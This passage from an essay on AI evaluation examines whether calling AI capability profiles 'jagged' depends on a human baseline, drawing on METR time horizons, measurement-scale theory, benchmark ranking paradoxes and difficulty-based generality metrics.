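Differences in release date also make models' profiles look more alike than they are. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. But Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises both figures. A school that tested pupils of all ages would likewise find that spelling scores correlated with long division scores, because both improve with age. Karpathy's remark that human abilities improve together from birth to adulthood describes the same sort of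 correlation. Neither correlation tells us much about how even a person's abilities are at a given age, or how even a model's are among models from the same year.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analyses 39 models from 2019 to 2025 as if they were people taking a battery of 14 tests. He points out that in psychology, "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities someone has. A set of models could therefore have perfectly correlated scores while all of them lacked most human abilities.

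When models are the baseline, a weakness they all share no longer shows up. If every model scored 10% on reading clocks, a score of 10% would be average. A machine baseline therefore hides many of the failures that led people to call AI jagged.

### How far people and models disagree about difficulty

If people and models found the same things hard, swapping the baseline would hardly matter. The largest body of evidence on this comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people about a second and the longest around 30 hours. The researchers used more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, ran 13 models on the tasks and fitted a curve for each model:

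P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. The slope β shows how quickly that chance falls as tasks take people longer. The formula uses human time in place of a separate number for how hard a task is for a model.

On these tasks, human time predicts difficulty for models fairly well. Models, like people, tend to have more trouble with a day's programming than with a minute's. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6, which means that a model's odds of failing multiply by about 1.8 each time the human time doubles. The relationship was even stronger on a set of competitive programming problems.

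This broad agreement leaves room for disagreement about particular tasks. The range from one second to 30 hours covers almost 17 doublings, so a trend can be strong over the whole range even when tasks of similar length differ a lot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

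Errors in the human times explain some of this. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length. With a slope of 0.6, a threefold error would move a predicted success rate of 50% to about 72% or 28%. That is a big change, but still far from always or never succeeding. The errors also flatten the fitted curve, so the true slope is probably steeper and the errors may explain more than this calculation suggests.

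In METR's 2026 analysis, models occasionally fail at tasks that take people very little time. To test how much this mattered, METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Without the failures on short tasks, the fitted curve could be much steeper, so it crossed 50% earlier. A measure that assumes people and models share an order of difficulty can therefore give a model a higher score for failing where people succeed. People also fail at trivial tasks, and METR mentions research that suggests they do so between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 times.

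The 2026 revision keeps the assumption. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and roughly doubled the number that take eight hours or longer. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the fitting, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR lists several extensions that it had not explored thoroughly enough to present, including one that allows a task's difficulty for models to differ from human time.

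METR's measure of difficulty also depends on whose time it uses. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming tasks to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A uniform slowdown would have left the tasks in the same order of difficulty, but this much variation suggests that the order differed between the two groups. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the method to another benchmark, bases its human baseline partly on a language model's estimates of how long a typical AI researcher would need.

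Disagreement is much greater between kinds of work. If human time measured difficulty equally well everywhere, a model's horizon would be about the same in each. METR compared nine benchmarks in July 2025 and found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, mathematics contests and programming. For visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, they were 40 to 100 times shorter. Some of that gap may come from clumsy tools, as the creators of one computer-use benchmark attributed 75% of the failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. The figures are also more than a year old. Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as the others, but were about two years behind. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* describes a mismatch in the other direction, where AI systems can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

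Even within one benchmark, how closely human and model difficulty agree can depend on the model. In METR's analysis of GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, those that took people longer seemed clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo, but much less so for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. There were too few questions to be sure, and when a model gets nearly everything right, its few errors reveal little about which questions are harder for it.

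*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tests the disagreement more directly. The lab wanted to place groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, on the same scale as the models. But most people get nearly everything right on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on GPQA, while many models do the opposite. A single index can't rank ARC-AGI as both easier and harder than GPQA, so the one-number version had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

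The researchers then estimated four abilities for each test-taker instead of one, which predicted scores much better. In late August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On abstract puzzles, they were probably ahead of average people but still behind experts. The researchers caution that the science result reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

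This is good evidence for the empirical part of step 4, but only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that newer models usually improve on older ones. Even so, four of their ten runs reached a different solution, in which the best models were still worse than average people at the puzzles.

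The choice of benchmarks probably also exaggerates the difference between human and machine difficulty. Kwa and colleagues point out that designers often pick tasks because current models struggle with them compared with people. On such tasks, difficulty for people will be a poor guide to difficulty for models. It is a better guide on METR's programming tasks, which METR did not choose in this way. How much human and machine difficulty differ therefore depends on which tasks are included.

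### A chimpanzee baseline

Bats are a popular example in arguments for the relative view, but nobody has given bats and people the same set of tests. Researchers have come closer with chimpanzees. In 2007, Inoue and Matsuzawa reported in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* that young chimpanzees remembered numerals better than human adults tested with the same apparatus and procedure. The six chimpanzees in the study were three mothers and their offspring.

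The best performer was a young male chimpanzee called Ayumu. Five numerals appeared on a touch screen for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and he had to recall their positions and order. He was right about 79% of the time, and none of nine people came close, so people seemed to have a gap in their abilities when measured against him.

Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, noticed that the chimpanzees had practised before the final measurements and the people had not. When they gave two people practice at the task, both became as accurate as Ayumu. Two people are a very small sample, and equal accuracy doesn't prove that they remembered the numerals in the same way as he did. But the result undermines the claim that the original gap was a difference between species.

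The same confusion can affect comparisons with AI. Developers train models on text that includes a great many exam-style problems, while the people who supply a baseline may be seeing that kind of problem for the first time. A model's lead over them then reflects practice as well as the kind of mind it has, and if the people practised more, both the size of the lead and which tasks look hard could change. People can't gain some abilities, such as flying, through practice. But for abilities they can train, a human baseline depends partly on what the people in the sample have practised.

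## Comparing scores on different tasks

An evaluator can use a group of people, AI models or chimpanzees to make scores on different tests comparable. According to step 2 of the relative argument, nobody can call a profile uneven without a common scale of difficulty. Measurement theory supports most of this step, but the common scale need not measure difficulty. How uneven a profile looks also depends on how the evaluator divides a system's work into tasks.

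### What a score can show

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them. On an *ordinal* scale, only the order matters, so any change that keeps the order is allowed. For example, a higher number on the mineral hardness scale means a harder mineral, but equal steps need not represent equal differences in hardness. On an *interval* scale such as Celsius, equal steps do represent equal differences. The allowed changes are multiplying every value by the same positive number and adding the same number to each, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A *ratio* scale such as length also has a true zero, so the only allowed change is a change of unit, such as from inches to feet.

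The type of scale determines which statistics make sense. Medians and percentiles need only an order, but means and standard deviations need an interval scale, which has equal steps. Stevens thought that intelligence tests use ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones. He didn't want to stop psychologists from calculating means on them, since this often led to useful results, but he warned that the means would be wrong to the extent that the steps were unequal.

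The jaggedness index J is a standard deviation of z-scores, so it needs an interval scale for each test. Suppose three people score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a test and a model scores 0.9, which gives the model a z-score of 1.84. If the examiner squares every score, the order stays the same but the model's z-score rises to 2.15. An advantage of the percentile method is that its result doesn't change, because the model outperforms 100% of the people either way.

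### Equal scores on unequal tests

Rescaling is a bigger problem for comparisons between tasks. Suppose a system gets 0.9 of the questions right in both history and geometry. A stricter examiner then gives credit in geometry only when a system gets two questions in a row right. If success on one question doesn't affect success on the next, this squares every system's geometry score. The ranking of systems in geometry stays the same, but the system in this example now scores 0.9 in history and 0.81 in geometry. A more generous examiner who allowed a second attempt at each geometry question would instead raise its geometry score to 0.99, making geometry its better subject.

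Real tests differ in the same way. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, for example, the human average depended on how many attempts counted.

A system that scores 0.9 on two tasks succeeds nine times in ten at both. That is a real similarity, and it matters to anyone who needs a reliable tool. But success rates still depend on how hard the examiner made each test. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) make the same objection to measuring generality by the variance of a system's scores in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*.

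Even a perfect scale for each task would not let us compare scores on different tasks. Weight and height both have ratio scales, but it makes no sense to ask whether a woman who weighs 70 kilograms and is 1.8 metres tall is heavier than she is tall. We can ask whether her weight or her height is more unusual, but that requires a population to compare her with.

### Whether a gap has narrowed

When people claim that a model has become less jagged, they are comparing changes on different tasks, and rescaling can affect these comparisons too. Loftus (1978) made this point about memory research in *On interpretation of interactions*. He imagined testing people's memory after 5 and 20 seconds under two conditions, such as studying the material once or several times. If the share of correct answers falls more in one condition, a psychologist would normally conclude that people forget faster in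 that condition.

Loftus objected that psychologists care about the information in people's memories, and that nobody knows exactly how this translates into the chance of a correct answer. He drew four curves that could connect the two, and all four fit the same results. Under two of them, people forgot faster in the condition where scores fell more. Under the third, they forgot equally fast in both conditions, and under the fourth, they forgot more slowly in the condition where scores fell more.

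Some made-up scores show how the problem affects AI:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| History, correct answers | 80% | 90% |
| Geometry, correct answers | 20% | 60% |
| Gap in percentage points | 60 | 30 |
| History, errors | 20% | 10% |
| Geometry, errors | 80% | 40% |
| Geometry errors for each history error | 4 | 4 |

The gap between the new model's history and geometry scores is 30 percentage points, half the old model's 60. But the new model makes half as many errors in both subjects, so it still makes 4 geometry errors for each history error, and its unevenness hasn't changed on a scale that counts halvings of the error rate. If it had scored 95% in history instead of 90%, it would have been less uneven than the old model in percentage points (35 instead of 60) but more uneven in error rates (8 geometry errors for each history error instead of 4).

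There is often no obvious reason to prefer one of these scales. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give a driving example that Loftus suggested. On a trip of 100 kilometres, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The two increases are equal when measured in speed but not when measured in time saved. Wagenmakers and colleagues also checked citations, textbooks and journal articles and questioned students and faculty. They concluded that experimental psychologists were still mostly unaware of the problem 33 years after Loftus's paper.

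Loftus found that one kind of pattern, a crossover, remains after any order-preserving change to the scores. Suppose system X scores 0.9 in history and 0.8 in geometry, while system Y scores 0.5 in history and 0.6 in geometry. X does better in history than in geometry, and Y does the reverse. If a single increasing curve relates all four scores to ability, as Loftus assumed for his experiment, the same pattern holds for ability whatever the curve's shape.

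But each test may need its own curve. An examiner could regrade geometry alone so that 0.8 becomes 0.9 and 0.6 becomes 0.5, and both profiles would then be flat. With separate curves, a crossover is certain to survive only when X beats Y on one test and loses to Y on the other.

### The same problem with welfare

Economists face a similar problem when they compare how well off different people are. Sen (1974) imagines dividing a fixed income among people who gain less from each extra unit as they get richer. A utilitarian picks the division with the highest total welfare, while someone who follows the philosopher John Rawls's maximin rule picks the one that is best for the worst-off person.

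These rules need different information. The utilitarian has to know whether Ann gains more than Bob loses, but not which of them is better off to begin with. The maximin rule requires knowing who is worse off, but not by how much. Tasks can take the place of people in this comparison, and AI systems can take the place of ways to divide the money:

| Judgement about welfare | Judgement about AI | What someone must compare |
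|---|---|---|
| Nobody is worse off under this division | X does at least as well as Y on every task | Nothing between people or tasks |
| Ann gains more than Bob loses | X's lead over Y in history is larger than Y's lead in geometry | Gains and losses |
| Bob is worse off than Ann | X is worse at geometry than at history | Levels |
| This division is more unequal | X's scores have a larger standard deviation than Y's | Levels and the differences between them |

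An evaluator who calls an AI system uneven must compare its levels on different tasks. To say that its strengths differ from people's, the evaluator only needs to compare how far it is ahead of or behind people on each task. The Rasch model of tests allows such comparisons even though nobody can set a common zero for people and AI models.

J gets its levels from a convention, which sets the human average to zero on every test.

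### Ranking systems without comparing tasks

Benchmark designers often average a system's scores over many tasks, which counts a point on one task the same as a point on any other. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) says that benchmarks usually follow "unspoken utilitarian principles".

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, show how this can affect a ranking. They treat a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. In one test, they added random labels to the answer keys of different tasks in the OpenLLM benchmark. This dilutes every model's score on a task without changing which models are better at it, so it shouldn't affect the ranking. But the order of the top models changed.

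A benchmark can avoid the problem by using only each task's ranking of the models. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can always satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Applied to benchmarks, one of these conditions is that adding another model should not change the order of the existing ones.

Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks. Four of the tasks rank three models A, B, C. Three rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, A, B. If the benchmark counts how often each model beats another, A and B tie with 10 wins out of 18. Now add a model D that is worse than B on all nine tasks and worse than A on six. B wins 19 of its 27 contests and A wins 16, so B moves ahead, although every task still ranks A, B and C as it did before. (The paper gives A 17 wins, but its own rankings give 16.)

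Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use rankings. They found that the more the order of models differed from task to task, the more the overall order could shift after irrelevant changes. An overall ranking is therefore least trustworthy when models have different strengths, which is when people are most likely to call them jagged.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic, because real benchmarks don't produce every possible set of votes. It treats measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as the voters. On a set of formal logic questions, most measures ranked GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, most ranked Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and most ranked GPT-3.5 above GPT-4, so the majority preferences formed a circle. Such circles appeared in 51 of 57 subjects. But in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures tested,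 the votes in every subject had a structure that guarantees a consistent majority ranking.

Even a perfectly consistent ranking of models would not show how uneven any of them is. A model that comes first in history and tenth in geometry may look uneven, but only relative to the other models on the leaderboard.

### How many tasks there are

Suppose a system scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three tasks, and everyone accepts these scores as comparable. Their standard deviation is 0.28. If an evaluator splits the first task into five subtasks and the system scores 0.9 on each, the standard deviation falls to 0.21, even though the system has not changed.

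When some scores are 0.9 and the rest are 0.3, with a share *p* of the list at 0.3, the standard deviation is

0.6 × √[p(1 − p)]

If a system scores 0.9 on some tasks and 0.3 on the rest, the standard deviation of its scores is highest, at 0.30, when the tasks are split evenly. With 99 tasks at 0.9 and one at 0.3, it is only 0.06. An evaluator could therefore make the system look smooth by dividing its strengths into many tasks and leaving its weakness as one.

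Reasonable choices about how to group abilities can affect whether one model looks more uneven than another. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities, three of which concern memory. Averaging those three scores into one would change the standard deviation from about 2.7 points to about 2.8 for GPT-4, and from about 3.1 to about 2.8 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 would no longer look noticeably more uneven than GPT-4.

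The range, which is the highest score minus the lowest, doesn't change when an evaluator adds a copy of a task. But it can grow when tasks are split more finely, because a score of 0.9 may be the average of subtask scores of 1.0 and 0.8. If every question is a separate task that a system gets either right or wrong, the range is 1 for any system that gets at least one right and at least one wrong. In that case, the standard deviation also adds no information beyond the average. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) points out that the variance of right-or-wrong results depends only on their average. Two systems that both get 70% of the questions right are therefore equally uneven by this measure, whichever questions they miss.

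### Ducklings and swans

Satosi Watanabe's "ugly duckling" theorem takes the dependence on a list much further. If every possible property counts equally, an ugly duckling has as much in common with a swan as two swans have with each other. In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe cites the theorem as an example of a kind of relativity that comes from logic and language. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* sets out the proof.

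An example with two pass-or-fail tests, one in history and one in geometry, shows why. A system can pass both, fail both, pass only history or pass only geometry. Any set of these four outcomes defines a property, such as "passes history" or "gets the same result on both tests", so there are 2⁴ = 16 properties. Any two systems with different results share exactly four of them. So a system that passes both tests has as much in common with one that fails both as with one that passes only history. The pattern-recognition blog 37steps explains that for *k* tests, there are 2ᵏ possible outcomes and 2 to the power of 2ᵏ properties.

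The same trick can make an uneven profile look even. A system that passes history and fails geometry looks uneven. But if we replace the geometry test with a "test" that a system passes by getting different results in history and geometry, the system passes both tests.

In this form, the theorem doesn't apply to tasks, because a task has a better and a worse result. The system passes the substitute test only by failing geometry, which isn't a skill. If all 16 properties counted as tests, every system would pass exactly eight, even one that fails both original tests. The systems differ again if we allow only combinations in which passing an original test never lowers the score. If we also leave out the combination that every system passes and the one that every system fails, four tests remain: history, geometry, both, and at least one. A system that passes both original tests passes all four,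 one that passes only history passes two, and one that fails both passes none.

Nelson Goodman's argument about similarity applies better here. In a passage that Blumson quotes, he pointed out that in a universe of three things, any two belong together in exactly two classes. If each class counts as a property, every pair therefore shares the same number of properties. Many complaints about jaggedness start from two tasks that seem alike, so given Goodman's argument, we need to ask which similarities count. For instance, the car question is worded much like one about whether to walk or drive to a café, where the car isn't needed.

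Blumson's solution is to give more weight to properties that are more natural or important. An evaluator can similarly weight tasks, for example by how often a job requires them. Splitting a task into five would then not change the result if the parts shared the task's weight and each had the same score as the original task. The evaluator still has to choose the weights, but doesn't have to base them on what people find difficult.

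### What remains without a common scale

When scores on different tasks can't be put on a common scale, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggest comparing two systems by counting the tasks each one wins, ties and loses. The clearest result is *dominance*, where one system does at least as well as the other on every task and better on at least one. Its closest equivalent in economics is the Pareto principle. Under the weak form of this principle, one state of society is better than another if every household prefers it. Boadway and Bruce (1984) call this a weak value judgement, meaning that most people accept it.

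GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten listed abilities and the same on the other three, so it dominates GPT-4. Changing any of the ten scales while preserving the order of its scores could not alter this, and neither could merging abilities by averaging their scores. Splitting an ability into narrower ones might, because both models scored 4 for memory retrieval, and GPT-4 could be better at some part of it.

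In most pairs of minds, neither dominates the other. If two systems were equally likely to win any given task, and the results were independent, the chance that one of them would win all ten of ten tasks would be 1 in 512. Real abilities are correlated, which makes dominance more common, especially between an old model and its successor. But Hernández-Orallo and colleagues expect dominance to be likely only when the correlation between tasks is strong. Between different kinds of mind, a single task can rule it out. A pocket calculator beats everyone at long division but loses at almost everything else, so neither it nor a person dominates the other. Once each side has won a task, adding more tasks cannot make either one dominant.

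We can still learn about unevenness from these unranked pairs. Suppose people beat a model on the car question and lose to it on an algebra problem. If both had flat profiles on some common scale, either one would score higher on both tasks or they would tie on both, which contradicts the results. So on any common scale that preserves the order within each task, at least one of them is uneven. A scale on which every system looks flat exists only if the systems rank in the same order on every task.

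But an evaluator can choose scales that make people's scores look even across tasks and the model's look uneven, or the reverse. Step 2 is therefore right that whether a particular system counts as jagged depends on a common scale. It also depends on the list of tasks. Human difficulty is only one possible scale, and the list doesn't have to be based on human abilities.

A delivery company, for instance, could score a system on each task in its business by how much money the system saves. These scores could be compared without asking how hard people find the work. Human difficulty might still affect them indirectly, because companies often pay more for skills that few people have. Scoring each task by the electricity a system uses would avoid this, but a system that uses little electricity on a task isn't necessarily good at it.

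## Difficulty and generality defined without human test-takers

A maze with 40 junctions is bigger than one with four, no matter who is solving it. Facts like this might provide a scale of difficulty that isn't based on anyone's test results. If so, human difficulty isn't the only scale available, and step 3 of the relative argument is false. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues built a measure of evenness on such scales, and a group including some of the same researchers has since developed scales for language models.

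### Difficulty from the problem itself

Difficulty is *intrinsic* when it is defined by the properties of a problem or the resources needed to solve it, such as the size of a maze, the amount of distortion in a photograph or the number of smells a rat has to remember. Difficulty is *extrinsic* when it is defined by test-takers' results, such as the share of people or AI models that fail a question.

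Extrinsic difficulty is especially easy to distort when the test-takers are programs, because anyone can copy them. For example, one of 20 agents taking a test might solve a few hard problems and nothing else. If somebody adds 1,000 copies of that agent, those problems become the easiest on the test, and the other 19 agents become the outliers. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that this can't happen with an intrinsic measure.

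One candidate for a universal intrinsic measure is Kt, which comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, adapts it to tasks. Take every program that does the task well enough, and add each program's length in bits to the logarithm of the number of steps it runs for. The smallest total is the difficulty of the task:

Kt = min [ length + log₂(steps) ]

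For example, a 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a total of 10 + 10 = 20. A 15-bit program that does the same job in 8 steps has a total of 15 + 3 = 18. If no other program has a lower total, Kt is 18.

The logarithm makes sense if we imagine a computer searching for the program by trying every possibility, shortest first. It would try roughly 2ᴸ programs before reaching one that is L bits long. If it ran each for the same number of steps, the total work would be 2ᴸ × steps, whose logarithm is L + log₂(steps). Kt is therefore roughly the logarithm of the work needed to find a solution from scratch and run it, so each extra point means twice as much work.

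Letter series illustrate the idea. To continue *aaaaaaa*, a program only needs the rule "write *a* again". In *aacaeag*, every second letter is *a*, and the letters in between go up the alphabet in twos (*a*, *c*, *e*, *g*). A program has to contain both patterns and switch between them, so it is longer and Kt is higher. People also find *aacaeag* harder, but the calculation of Kt doesn't use that fact.

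### Solving everything up to a point

A pocket calculator fails when numbers have too many digits, but most people would still call it a general multiplier. They wouldn't say that about a calculator that could multiply only even numbers. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo use this comparison to argue that an agent with limited resources will always fail at some problems, but it is general if it fails because problems are too hard and not because they are of the wrong kind.

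The 2021 measure turns this into a number. First, choose a difficulty scale h. Then let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that an agent solves. A plot of ψ(h) against h is the *agent characteristic curve*. The area under it is the agent's *capability*:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

The next quantity, called the first moment, gives successes on harder problems more weight:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

Both integrals run from 0 upwards. They give the *spread*, and *generality* is one divided by the spread:

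S = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality = 1/S

Suppose an agent solves every problem up to difficulty Ψ and none harder. The average difficulty of the problems it solves, M/Ψ, is then Ψ/2, so 2M equals Ψ² and the spread is 0. If the agent swaps some easy successes for hard ones, M rises while Ψ stays the same, and the spread grows.

Here are three imaginary agents with the same capability, on problems with difficulties from 0 to 10:

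| Agent | What it solves | Ψ | M | S | 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Patchy | Half of the problems at every level up to 10 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Inverted | Nothing up to 5, everything from 5 to 10 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

All three would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of problems at every difficulty level, so their average scores wouldn't distinguish them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised version of generality to compare tests with different difficulty scales. It is 1 for Steady, 0 for Patchy and −1 for Inverted.

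The size of a spread depends on the difficulty scale having equal steps, so stretching part of the scale would change Patchy's 5. Steady's spread would stay at 0 if the problems kept the same order, because Steady would still solve everything below some point. Defining perfect generality therefore requires only ranking the problems by difficulty.

If two agents both have a spread of 0 on the same scale, the more capable one dominates, meaning it solves everything the other solves. An independent difficulty scale could also show who is uneven when people solve the car question but fail an algebra problem, and a model does the reverse. Whoever solves the harder problem and fails the easier one is uneven on this pair. That is the model if the car question is easier, and people if the algebra problem is easier.

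The measure does not distinguish an unreliable agent from a specialist. Patchy's spread is 5 whether it tosses a coin for every answer or solves all of the algebra and none of the geometry.

A simpler approach would be to take the variance of an agent's scores. This raises problems of comparing scores and grouping tasks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also object that variance ignores difficulty, so it penalises an agent for passing easy tasks and failing hard ones, as we should expect any limited agent to do.

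One example has six tasks of four questions each, and two agents that both average 0.625. The first agent gets some questions right on every task, so its variance across tasks is only 0.016. The second fails two tasks completely and has a variance of 0.203, but it does well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. The first does about equally badly at every difficulty level because it gets every question in one subject wrong, a gap that its low variance doesn't show.

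### A later version that goes wrong

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that AI evaluation should be about generality instead of intelligence. They think intelligence tests assume a hidden quality that nobody has managed to define, whereas evaluators can observe how widely a system succeeds. They also argue that an average score isn't enough, because two models with the same average would behave very differently on a new set of tasks if one failed only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest.

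This is a good argument for the characteristic curve, but their formulas don't match it. They first define generality as a model's average performance over a range of tasks, which is the kind of measure they go on to reject. They then define a spread that they say follows the 2021 paper:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² · ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the problems the agent solves. The formula measures how far the agent's successes lie from their own average difficulty, not how far they depart from a clean cut-off.

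Applied to imaginary agents, the formula gives Steady a spread of about 3.2 instead of 0. A narrow specialist that solved only problems of difficulty 9 to 10 would have a spread of about 0.3, so it would score as about 11 times as general as Steady. An agent that solved every problem up to difficulty 10 would have a spread of 9.1, worse than Patchy's 6.5. The 2021 formula gives the specialist a spread of about 4.2 and the agent that solves everything a spread of 0, as it should.

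Dhar and colleagues' case for looking at difficulty doesn't depend on this formula. But the episode shows that "generality" can refer to very different calculations, some of which give high scores to the jagged systems they are supposed to detect.

### People, programs and animals on the same scales

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried their measure on people, animals and programs. The programs date from 2021 or earlier, so the results are evidence about the method, not current AI.

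The letter series are the most useful test of step 3, because their difficulty came from Kt. Forty-eight people and 12 programs attempted them. Some of the programs were very crude, such as those that answered every series with the same letter. Two others looked for arithmetic progressions, which move through the alphabet in fixed steps. These two reached high capabilities, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series of the kind they were made for and failed easy ones with a different pattern.

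That is very close to what people complain about in language models, and the scale didn't come from anyone's test results. This is a counterexample to the claim that every available measure of unevenness refers to human performance. The same may not be possible for everything language models do, because the researchers generated these series in a way that made Kt available.

People weren't smooth on this scale either. Their normalised generality averaged 0.45, well short of 1. MagicHaskeller, a program not designed for letter series, was fairly typical of the people in both capability and generality.

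People looked even more uneven on mazes. The researchers gave 496 participants 23 mazes and asked them to find a route that collected as many yellow dots as possible. Difficulty depended on features such as maze size, how densely the dots were packed and how many steps the route needed. Normalised generality averaged 0.31 and was below 0 for about 13% of participants, who did relatively worse on the easier mazes. The researchers suggest that some of them followed strategies that suit only certain mazes, such as always staying near the middle.

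So people can be jagged, as the relative view predicts. But the argument concluded that they look jagged to another kind of mind, whereas the comparison here was with the mazes.

In another study, people and simple programs took a test based on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Across 140 experiments, the two groups were similarly capable, but the programs were more general. The jaggedness index J could never give this result with a human baseline, because the average person would have a perfect score of 0.

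The result calls for some caution because it compares groups, and pooling several agents into one curve adds their differences in capability to the spread. Suppose half of a group solves everything up to difficulty 3 and the other half solves everything up to 7. Every member has a spread of 0, but the group's spread is 2. The programs might therefore have had a smaller spread than the people partly because their capabilities were more alike.

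In a test of object recognition, people saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. The data came from 1,472 people, five macaque monkeys and six types of neural network, and difficulty depended on how distorted the picture was. People had the highest capability and the highest generality. On the easiest pictures, people and monkeys were always right more than 60% of the time, which wasn't true of any of the networks. The pictures covered only a small range of difficulties, though, so it isn't clear how far these results extend.

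A low generality score can also mean that the difficulty scale is flawed. In a memory test, ten rats had to distinguish a new smell from earlier ones, and difficulty was the number of smells to remember, up to 71. The rats' normalised generality averaged 0.28. Their memories may have been patchy, or the number of smells may not be what makes the test hard for a rat, and the score alone doesn't show which. The researchers who ran the original experiment had already suggested that the test may not measure the same thing as human working memory. The same doubt applies to the results for people in the mazes.

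The choice of scale matters even when both candidates are intrinsic. The iris data set, a standard exercise in statistics, contains measurements of 150 flowers from three species. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that had to name the species, and they measured the difficulty of each flower in two ways:

| Difficulty of a flower | Most capable program | Most general program | Correlation between capability and generality |
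|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its ten most similar flowers that belong to another species | Neural network | Decision tree with a statistical rule at the end of each branch | −0.32 |
| Number of steps a decision tree takes to classify it | Linear discriminant | Support vector machine | 0.11 |

The programs and their answers were the same in both rows, but changing the scale changed which program was most even and whether more capable programs tended to be more or less even. No human test-takers were involved. A defender of the relative view could therefore give up the claim about humans and say that unevenness is relative to a *measure of difficulty*. That claim is much weaker than the original, but the iris results support it.

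### Eighteen scales for language models

Letter series and irises are very different from what people ask chatbots to do. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to cover much more of what people ask with a collection of graded questions called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels".

Of the 18 scales, eleven describe mental skills such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds, five describe areas of knowledge, and two describe how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale has levels from 0 to "5 or above", and each level has a written description and three example questions. In one well-known puzzle, the solver has to say where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. This puzzle might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and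 at level 0 for working with quantities.

The language model GPT-4o applied these descriptions to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Zhou and colleagues compared a sample of these ratings with levels that five people had agreed on, and the correlation averaged 0.86 across the scales.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers use only questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. This keeps them from attributing a failure to weak chemistry when the question was mainly hard to read. They calculate the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a curve that falls as the level rises. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

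Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if they repeated the hardest questions 500 times, its score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. They also stress that, unlike a leaderboard position, the ability doesn't depend on how other models did.

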